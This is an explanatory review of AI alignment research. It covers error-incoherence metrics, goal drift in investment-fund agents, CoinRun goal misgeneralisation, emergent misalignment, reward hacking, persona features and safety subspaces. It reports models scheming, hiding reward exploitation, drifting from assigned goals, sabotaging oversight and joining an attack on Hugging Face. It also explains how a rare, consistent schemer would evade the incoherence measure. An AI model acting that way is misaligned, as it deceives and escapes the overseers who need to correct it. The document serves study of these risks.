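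An incoherent agent can still be powerful. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its raw ability multiplied by the share of that ability it uses coherently. If raw ability rises tenfold while the share falls from 80% to 40%, the agent becomes five times as effective. His critics add that humans are incoherent too, yet they still decide what happens to gorillas.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

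Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with a measurement. They gave a model the same question many times and compared its answers with the right one. *Bias* is how far the model's average answer lies from the right answer, and *variance* is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance},\qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}.$$

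A score of 0 means the model errs the same way every time, and a score of 1 means none of its errors are consistent. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error. The score measures how inconsistent the errors are, not how many there are, so a model can make fewer errors than another and still have higher error-incoherence.

They calculated bias and variance in several ways, with similar results. The version based on the Brier score is the easiest to work out by hand. The score treats an answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option, and adds up the squared differences between that list and the correct one.

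A simple case, which isn't in their paper, shows how the measure treats rare failures. Suppose the right answer is A, and a model chooses A except that with probability *p* it chooses B. Each wrong answer differs from the correct list by 1 at A and by 1 at B, so it has an error of 2. The average answer gives A a probability of 1 − *p* and B a probability of *p*. Therefore

$$\text{Error}=2p,\qquad \text{Bias}^2=p^2+p^2=2p^2,\qquad \text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{2p-2p^2}{2p}=1-p.$$

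If *p* is 0.1, the error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.02 and the error-incoherence is 0.9. Suppose B is a deliberate misdeed, and an agent repairs nine programs out of ten but puts the same back door into the rest. Its error-incoherence is close to that of a hot mess, even though its failures all serve one purpose.

The table compares this with a model that spreads its wrong answers evenly over three wrong options.

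| Chance of a wrong answer | Error-incoherence if the wrong answer is always the same | Error-incoherence if three wrong answers are equally likely |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The measure separates uniform failures from scattered ones fairly well when a model is usually wrong. But when a model is usually right, as one would expect of a capable model on most tasks, the score is close to 1 for both kinds of failure. A researcher looking for rare but purposeful failures would do better to exclude the successes and measure how often two failures agree. In the table's second column they always agree, and in the third they agree one time in three.

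Failures that depend on context cause a similar problem. For the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues drew three answers to each question after each of ten sets of worked examples. A model that always went wrong after one set, and never after the other nine, would give three wrong answers out of 30. If those three answers were the same, it would again score 0.9, even though a fixed rule determined its behaviour.

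### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They describe these as the frontier models of summer 2025, and there seems to be no published replication on newer ones. The models answered difficult science questions from GPQA, questions from MMLU, and safety questions on matters such as self-preservation. They also worked as agents on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, which unit tests check automatically. Nearly all the experiments used at least 30 samples per question.

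Their most reliable result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. It was also higher on software repairs that took more actions. The safety questions showed the same pattern. In an extreme example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposed answers on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected.

For the software repairs, the score's practical meaning follows from its definition. If a model passes a unit test with probability *s*, the error is 1 − *s*, the squared bias is (1 − *s*)² and the variance is *s*(1 − *s*), so the error-incoherence for that test is *s*. Over many tests, the score is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again. So as tasks got longer, a second attempt might have avoided a larger share of the failures. The score doesn't show why the model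 failed.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell as the models grew, but on hard questions variance fell more slowly than bias. As a hypothetical example, if a larger model cut squared bias from 0.3 to 0.1 and variance from 0.3 to 0.2, total error would halve while error-incoherence rose from 0.50 to 0.67. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models didn't. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

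Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser. A hand-written program moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables, and networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to predict its next step. Each network then produced 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As network size increased, the networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

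However, the variance in this experiment came from the different starting points, which makes it closer to variation between contexts than to variation between repeated runs. Each network always output its most probable token, so two runs from the same starting point would have been identical. The networks also had only one objective to learn, which their training data demonstrated at every step.

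Averaging several answers, or *ensembling*, reduced error-incoherence. Using 320 answers by o4-mini to each GPQA question, the researchers found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the example with one repeated wrong answer and *p* = 0.1, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.018, the total error from 0.2 to 0.038, and error-incoherence to about 0.47. But an agent can't average over repeated attempts at an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

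### Whether longer reasoning causes the scatter

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence.

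This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but one critic thinks something else about the questions could still explain the result. A short argument might lead to only one or two of the options, whereas a long one might lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model made them. A model may also reason for longer on attempts where it has already become confused, in which case the confusion would cause the extra length.

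Researchers would have to control the length of a model's reasoning to find out whether length itself causes scatter. The closest they came was to raise the *reasoning budget*, a setting that lets a model think for longer. This slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to notice and correct its mistakes. Long reasoning looks like a good warning sign that an answer may not be repeatable, but there is little evidence that making a model think for longer makes it more erratic.

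Another critic finds the correlation trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes, that mistakes are variance, and that nobody would expect a model to have worse goals on harder tasks, so variance's share of the error must rise. But a model can make the same mistake every time, and that counts as bias. Bias did rise on the questions that took longer, but variance rose more steeply, which the researchers couldn't have known without measuring both.

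### What "incoherence" was supposed to mean

In the abstract of the conference version, *The Hot Mess of AI* called its measure "incoherence". Critics objected that this had little to do with whether a system pursues consistent goals, since a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. One author agreed that the word had caused confusion. He said the paper studied only whether errors are consistent across samples, not how many errors a model makes or whether its errors within one transcript point the same way. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the authors also rewrote parts of their blog post, which one of them admitted had been sloppy.

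They disagreed more about the effect of model size. A critic said that the abstract emphasised the cases in which larger models' errors were more incoherent, although in most of the experiments incoherence had stayed level or fallen. An author answered that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison showed a clear increase. But those two were the opinion survey and the small imitation optimisers. In the language models, whether incoherence rose or fell with size depended on how difficult the questions were. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship as inconsistent, which fits the evidence.

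### From exam questions to superintelligence

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

They give two theoretical reasons. One is that a language model traces a path through a huge space of possible states as it writes or acts, and almost none of the systems that could do this would act as optimisers of a fixed goal. A critic replied that almost none of them would write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. One author agreed and said this was the point, since developers have to work for every such property. But then the argument is no reason to expect consistent pursuit of a goal to be harder to train than any other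 property, and developers are working hard to build agents that can finish long tasks.

Their other, better reason is that small deviations accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and that many real-world actions are irreversible. How much this matters depends on how well a model can detect its own mistakes, and models may get better at this as they become more capable.

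Critics also doubt that errors on exam questions reveal much about goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry probably lacks knowledge, and this kind of bias is very different from having a harmful goal. One author replied that measured trends in AI have often held from small systems up to very capable ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. That is a fair defence of extrapolating error rates, but it is weaker here because the argument also assumes that consistent error corresponds to a misaligned goal, which the exam questions don't test.

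The most useful argument for a connection came from a commenter. A competent agent with the wrong goal would normally know which action served that goal best, so it would have no reason to choose at random and its failures would be consistent. If it picked a new goal every day, it would keep undoing its own work. Erratic failures would therefore be some evidence that no such agent exists. However, an agent that wants to avoid detection may have good reason to act unpredictably. The argument also applies better within a run than between runs, because a model could begin each run with a different aim and pursue it competently until the end.

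The same distinction matters in an exchange about very capable models, in which a critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias a thousand times smaller, and asked why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. An author replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any unwanted goal would differ between copies and over time. He also said that a deceptive schemer, an AI that hides its real aims, would show up as bias because it would consistently cause an unwanted outcome. But a schemer that acted in one run out of a thousand, always in the same way, would have an error-incoherence of 0.999, and one that behaved well in every test would have no errors to measure.

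Hägele and colleagues make an exception for faulty training objectives, which could lead a very capable model to go wrong consistently. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second departure was not serious in their test questions. Where it is serious, they expect it to dominate as models improve, because better training removes the other sources of error but brings the model closer to the faulty objective. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a loophole.

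### Longer tasks and what they measure

Some critics thought it absurd to suggest that capable agents might become more erratic, given that companies are competing to build agents that can work for longer. They had in mind measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) later described a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

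In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. The trend in time horizons therefore can't show whether the most capable models of late 2026 remain dependable over several days.

Longer horizons support the argument that long tasks require a steady purpose, at least while they last. They are also compatible with Hägele and colleagues' findings, because a horizon measures how often a model succeeds and error-incoherence measures how inconsistent its failures are. Suppose a model completes half of its attempts at ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It might always complete the same five and never the others, which would give an error-incoherence of 0. With the same success rate, it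 might instead complete each of the ten on half of its attempts, which would give 0.5.

### Agents that lose hold of an assigned goal

To see whether a model keeps one goal during a task, researchers have to observe it under pressure to abandon that goal. *Goal drift*, which is distinct from persona drift, is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal as the task goes on.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a fictional investment fund. The system prompt told an agent, for example, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news of richer competitors and emails from people who wanted more profit, but no direct order to change its goal. The drift score measured how far the share of its budget put into suitable stocks fell compared with a run without pressure. A drop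 from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when they were told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when they were told to minimise emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted more than the other two when profit was the goal. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its only one greatly reduced the drift. Messages caused the most drift when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, as when an email argued that more profit would help pension funds. The drift looks more like values from training overriding a weakly worded instruction than like random error.

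In a harder test, the agents first had to maximise profit for a while and then return on their own to cutting emissions. Most drifted more when the first phase lasted longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause of the drift. A long filler message caused much less drift than a long first phase, which suggests that distance from the original instruction doesn't fully explain it. But when they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. They infer that the agents were mostly continuing the pattern of behaviour in their own history. They call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't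 statistically significant.

Newer models resist ordinary pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 quarters, only GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, drifted beyond small fluctuations. But when the newer models took over an account from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the investment experiments. This supports the explanation that agents continue a pattern, and it matters in practice because agents often take over work that other agents began.

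The results also varied considerably between runs of the same model. Menon and colleagues conclude that resistance to inherited drift is brittle and sensitive to small changes in context. Each run had its own selection of stocks and messages, so the variation can't all be due to randomness in the model's sampling.

In one of their tests, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to call for lower emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, consistently kept pursuing profit. In almost every run, the agent followed one goal or the other nearly perfectly, so the agents that failed were competently pursuing the old goal rather than behaving erratically. In another test, however, several agents put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission ones they already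 held, which looks more like incomplete work than a rival goal.

A model's general obedience didn't reliably predict its resistance to drift. When the user's message openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the models that inherited drift. A second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, suggested that the effect of an inherited history also depended heavily on the setting.

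Coding agents can drift more readily in one direction than another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested coding agents on a series of tasks with a constraint to observe throughout. The agents broke some constraints much more readily than others, and the paper identifies three likely influences: how well the constraint fitted the model's values, pressure from the surroundings, and accumulated context. If a model breaks one kind of rule far more often than its opposite, its failures are partly systematic, even if nobody can predict which run will fail.

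### Why identical agents act differently

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents the same instructions repeatedly and compared which tools they used, in what order and with what inputs. Their written answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when they had used the same tools in the same order. Tool inputs were 28% less consistent with vague instructions than with precise ones, a larger effect than the choice of model. In such cases, the agents may differ because they fill gaps in the instructions in different but equally acceptable ways.

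The study also traced 60% of the divergence to the first two steps, so an agent may do most of its work in circumstances that its own early choices created and that its copies never face. Early steps aren't necessarily special, though, because if runs separated at a constant rate of 37% per step, about 60% of them would separate within two steps.

Misbehaviour in 2026 also varied between runs. A count attributed to the UK AI Security Institute gives 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

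Scoring each run or agent only as having misbehaved or not would give an error-incoherence of about 0.92 for the Institute's runs and 0.42 for the OpenAI agents. Neither number would measure whether the agents that misbehaved shared an aim. But the 700 agents took part in the same attack, which would be unlikely if their misbehavior were accidental and unrelated.

The counts also don't show that identical agents made different choices by chance, because agents in different runs may have acted differently after seeing different files, messages or tool results. To test whether chance played a role, investigators could restart an agent many times from the same saved point, just before it misbehaved. If it misbehaved every time, its circumstances would explain the difference. If it misbehaved only sometimes, they could check whether the bad runs all led to the same outcome.

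## Can values be changed in a trained network without changing its abilities?

If investigators found that misbehaving agents shared an unwanted aim, developers would want to remove the aim and keep the agents' skills. Whether they could do this depends on two claims that people often conflate. The first is that values and abilities are *separable*, meaning that one can change while the other stays the same. The second is that they are *modular*, meaning that each has its own place in the network, where a developer can edit it without side effects.

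Suppose an owner retrains her cleaning robot until it cleans the attic before the kitchen. If it still opens doors and finds rubbish as well as before, the retraining has changed its values but not its abilities. But the retraining may also have altered weights throughout the network, and the robot may now chase the cat as well. Evidence that values can be changed without changing abilities is therefore not enough to show that the two are modular.

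### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration that an agent can keep its skills while pursuing an unintended goal uses a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with many computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still found its way through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

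To count as goal misgeneralisation, the agent must earn little reward and also behave as if it had a goal. Langosco and colleagues define the second condition with Orseau and colleagues' comparison between "agent" and "device" descriptions:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

Here τ is the record of what the system did. The condition requires τ to be more probable under the agent description, which excludes systems that have stopped working. An agent that only jumped in place would also miss the coin, but its behavior could be explained without a goal.

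Small changes to the training levels changed the agents' goal. When only 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin from further experience of the new levels, without any information about reward in them.

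So agents with much the same skills can end up with either goal, which is the first claim. However, most of these agents learned their goals from scratch, which is different from changing the goal of a trained network. It is also debatable whether the original agent had the wrong goal or just did not know that the coin was what earned the points. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training was consistent with either goal, yellow things or lines.

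The experiment does not support modularity, and one detail counts against it. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic's predictions also depended on location. After training, only the actor determines the agent's moves, so correcting the critic then would not change where the agent ran, even though the critic seems the obvious place to look for the system's values. The edits to the maze-solving network come closer to changing a goal in place, though they may have changed what the network perceived.

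### When a narrow lesson spreads

Emergent misalignment is the clearest evidence against modularity in language models. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The trained model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This broad misalignment did not appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to what the answers imply about the Assistant's character in each case.

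Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how general the effect is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the copies 44 other questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

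Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct answers produced none. One copy trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect doesn't depend on damaging earlier safety training.

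Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment when Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A grader's score carries much less information than a written answer, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy for a model to learn, perhaps because the model already represents it. In this experiment, the models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it.

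These models could still write fluently. Turner and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers still made sense. This supports the claim that values can change while some abilities remain. It is weaker evidence about harder abilities, because an answer can make sense without being clever, and the training had taught many of these models to give wrong answers.

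It counts more heavily against modularity, because the researchers set out to change one habit and changed many others. A better training method might teach the narrow habit alone, though. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for one by varying the learning schedule on one narrow dataset. They found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

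Zhang and colleagues also found that some questions brought out the misalignment much more than others, and that the activations a question produced *before* the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. The effects of the training seem to spread along connections already in the network, so a developer would have to map those connections before predicting what an edit will do.

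Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of the misalignment they had measured in the model trained on insecure code by training it on just 120 examples of secure code. Training it on the same amount of correct health advice instead left only 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice can therefore largely reverse a broad change of values while removing less of the habit that caused it than retraining on secure code does.

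### Learning to cheat

Few companies would deliberately train a model on thousands of wrong answers, but many accidentally reward cheating. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of this more realistic case. They trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own production training. The model learned to cheat on a large share of the tasks and also misbehaved in ways that nobody had trained it to.

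Safety training afterwards only partly helped. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who later examined the same models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that the training produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted when the model worked as a coding agent. The training had changed the model's behaviour in one kind of situation without changing a value that applied everywhere.

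The UK AI Security Institute has tried to reproduce the result with models whose weights are public. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used two Olmo 3 models and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most settings. In a second version of the experiment, the models knew about the cheats only from reading about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this version, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

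The wider misalignment was much less consistent. The table shows the Olmo models that had read the documents, each trained twice with different random starting conditions.

| Model and run | Average rate over six tests | "Frame Colleague" test | Betley and colleagues' questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.1% |
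| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 2.7% |

Most of the average in the first row comes from one test. On the other five, that model misbehaved only 2.4% of the time on average. A comparison model given the same training with the cheats disabled also became slightly more misaligned, which makes it less certain that cheating caused the rise in the smaller Olmo. A model can learn to cheat without becoming much more misaligned in general. Similarly, the OpenAI team had found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

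Another of Golechha and colleagues' results bears on whether developers can add knowledge to a model without changing its values. Training on the documents about cheating raised the misalignment scores of two of the four models, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, before any reinforcement learning had rewarded cheating. The other two models' scores did not change significantly. The documents mostly did not make the models more likely to cheat, so the new information apparently changed how Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B behaved in other matters. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such rise. The replication was an extreme test because the researchers hadn't mixed any ordinary text into the documents, and a model trained on the same articles among millions of others might be less affected.

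### Directions that control a trait

When training changes many kinds of behaviour at once, something inside the network may connect them. Wang and colleagues looked for such a connection with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction in the activations. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, which it learned from the kind of text used in pre-training.

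They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, and tested each by adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. They limited the strength of these edits so that no more than 10% of answers stopped making sense.

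The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. Misalignment appeared in the answers when 25% of the health-advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

The other features affect behaviour in different ways, so this direction alone does not control whether the network behaves well or badly. Adding the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. No trained model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. Models trained on insecure code talked more about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give the user harmful advice.

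A direction found in an already misaligned model might only reflect the damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a small set of persona directions before the model is misaligned and comparing their effects with those of the same number of random directions. The paper treats these persona directions as a cause that predates the harmful training. It also cites earlier work in which separately trained models ended up with nearly the same direction for misalignment. Together with the OpenAI experiments, this evidence makes it likely that narrow training strengthens something already present in the model.

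These findings help developers who want to detect or reduce a trait, but they don't show that the trait is modular. Pushing on one direction can change a trait even if many other parts of the network also produce it, and the same direction may serve other purposes. The limit on senseless answers rules out the crudest side effects, but a model could keep writing sensible sentences after losing some of its skill at mathematics.

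### Whether safety has its own part of the weights

Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data are harmless. If safety had its own part of the weights, a developer could protect that part and train the rest freely. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025).

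In one of their experiments, they trained models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on a maths test rose from 47% to about 60%. Its average harmfulness, which another model scored on a scale from 1 to 5, also rose, from 1.55 to 2.16. A developer would hope to keep the improvement in maths and cancel the increase in harmfulness.

To find candidates for a safety region, they subtracted a model's weights before alignment training from its weights afterwards, and took the directions in which the weights had moved most. They did the same for training aimed only at safety. Let Δ be the change that later training makes to the weights, and let *P* be the operation that keeps only the part of a change lying along the chosen directions. The share of the change that lies there is

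$$\mathcal{E}=\frac{\lVert P\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a network had only two weights, the chosen direction was the first weight, and later training changed the weights by (3, 4). Then *P*Δ is (3, 0), and the share is 9/25, or 36%.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that the chosen directions did not contain a larger share of the change from harmful training than of the change from maths training. Directions specific to safety should contain a larger share. Changes along the chosen directions affected harmfulness more than equally large changes along random ones, but they also affected maths skill more. When the researchers removed the chosen directions from the mixed training, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. They conclude that these directions are not specific to safety, and that any change to the weights along them has a large effect on behaviour.

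Other directions might still have been specific to safety, so they also compared the changes with each other. In models with ordinary alignment training, the changes from training on maths and on harmful examples overlapped more with each other than either did with the changes from alignment. Similarly, the activations from two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently closer to each other than to those from harmless prompts.

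This need not contradict the toxic persona result, because overlap between large regions is a poor test for a single direction. Suppose two changes each span 100 directions and share 99 of them. The overlap is 99% by Ponkshe and colleagues' measure, but the one remaining direction could account for the whole difference between a helpful model and a harmful one. Their other tests might also miss such a direction, because they used the directions along which the weights had moved furthest.

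The two studies are compatible because researchers can adjust a trait along a direction even though safety training doesn't occupy a separate region of the weights that developers can protect. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear regions in fairly small models, with maths as the only useful skill, so they can't exclude a more complicated kind of separation. But several proposed defences rely on linear separation, and they didn't find it in any of the five models.

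### What safety training costs

If values and abilities share weights, teaching a model better values may damage its abilities. Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training made reasoning models less likely to produce harmful answers but worse at reasoning, a loss they named the "safety tax".

A loss of this kind shows that one way of training changes values and abilities together, not that every way must. Examples of refusals are often short, so a model trained on them may get worse at long chains of reasoning whatever happens to its values. Researchers could check this by training another copy on equally short answers that have nothing to do with safety. If that copy lost as much ability, the length of the answers would be a more convincing explanation than the shared weights.

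Easier methods can also improve behaviour. Lu and colleagues' activation capping reduced harmful answers with no overall loss on their tests of ability. But it leaves the weights unchanged, so it is closer to restraining the network's behaviour than to changing its values.

### Building the separation in

If ordinary training mixes values and abilities, developers could try to keep them apart from the beginning. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets a developer decide which weights learn from which examples. In ordinary training, an example *x* can adjust every weight in whatever way reduces the model's error *L*(*x*). Gradient routing multiplies each adjustment by a number between 0 and 1:

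$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\, m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta L(x).$$

The weights are θ, α sets the speed of learning, and *m*(*x*) is a list of multipliers, one per weight, that the developer chooses based on the content of the example *x*. If every text about viruses has a multiplier of 1 for a certain block of weights and 0 for the rest, what the model learns about viruses should collect in that block, which the developer can delete after training.

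So far researchers have mainly used the method to isolate knowledge. Cloud and colleagues used it to remove a chosen subject from a language model, and later versions, including Anthropic's selective gradient masking, have the same purpose. The resulting modularity is real but has little to do with values. Cloud and colleagues came closest to values in a small reinforcement-learning task, where they placed different behaviours in different modules.

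Extending this to a language model's values would be hard because somebody has to label the examples. A text about viruses is fairly easy to recognise, but a story in which a nurse tells a patient an unwelcome truth teaches a model about hospitals and English as well as honesty. If the developer sends the whole story to a "values" block, that block will also learn about hospitals, and deleting or replacing it will remove some of that knowledge. If the developer sends the story elsewhere, the model will learn something about honesty outside the block. Even perfect labels would not solve the problem Taylor raises with her obliqueness thesis, that a value expressed in the network's concepts may change when those concepts do.

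### What a shared workspace shows about goals

A network whose values are spread through its weights might still bring them together when it makes a decision. Gurnee and colleagues found something in language models that could make this possible. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They use the name *J-space* for the patterns made by combining a few of these directions at a time. They compare it to the "global workspace", which in one theory of the human brain is a small shared channel that many specialised systems can read from.

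The contents of the J-space affect what Claude does. When researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", Claude changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero.

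However, a shared workspace doesn't imply a shared goal. Members of a committee can write on one whiteboard and still want different things. Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in a model that had only been pre-trained, where it didn't favour any particular point of view. Post-training added the Assistant's reactions. For example, when a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, "WARNING" appeared in the post-trained model's workspace while the model was still reading the message. The workspace therefore exists before the Assistant does, and presumably other characters can use it too.

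A preference in the workspace also does not always decide what the model does. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then made it begin an answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became strongly active in the workspace, more than when the model had to begin with a factual mistake, but the model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases.

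Of two deliberately misaligned models, one seems to have had a standing objective and the other a contextual value. The first had learned to please the reward models used in training by exploiting their supposed biases, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its workspace at the start of its answers, even when it was only asked to multiply 17 by 23. The second, MacDiarmid and colleagues' cheating model, had words such as "fake" and "secretly" in its workspace on ordinary coding requests, but the researchers found no such sign on other subjects. Both models had a workspace, so finding a workspace in a network doesn't tell us which to expect. The first case is also weak evidence about ordinary models, because researchers had trained the objective into it.

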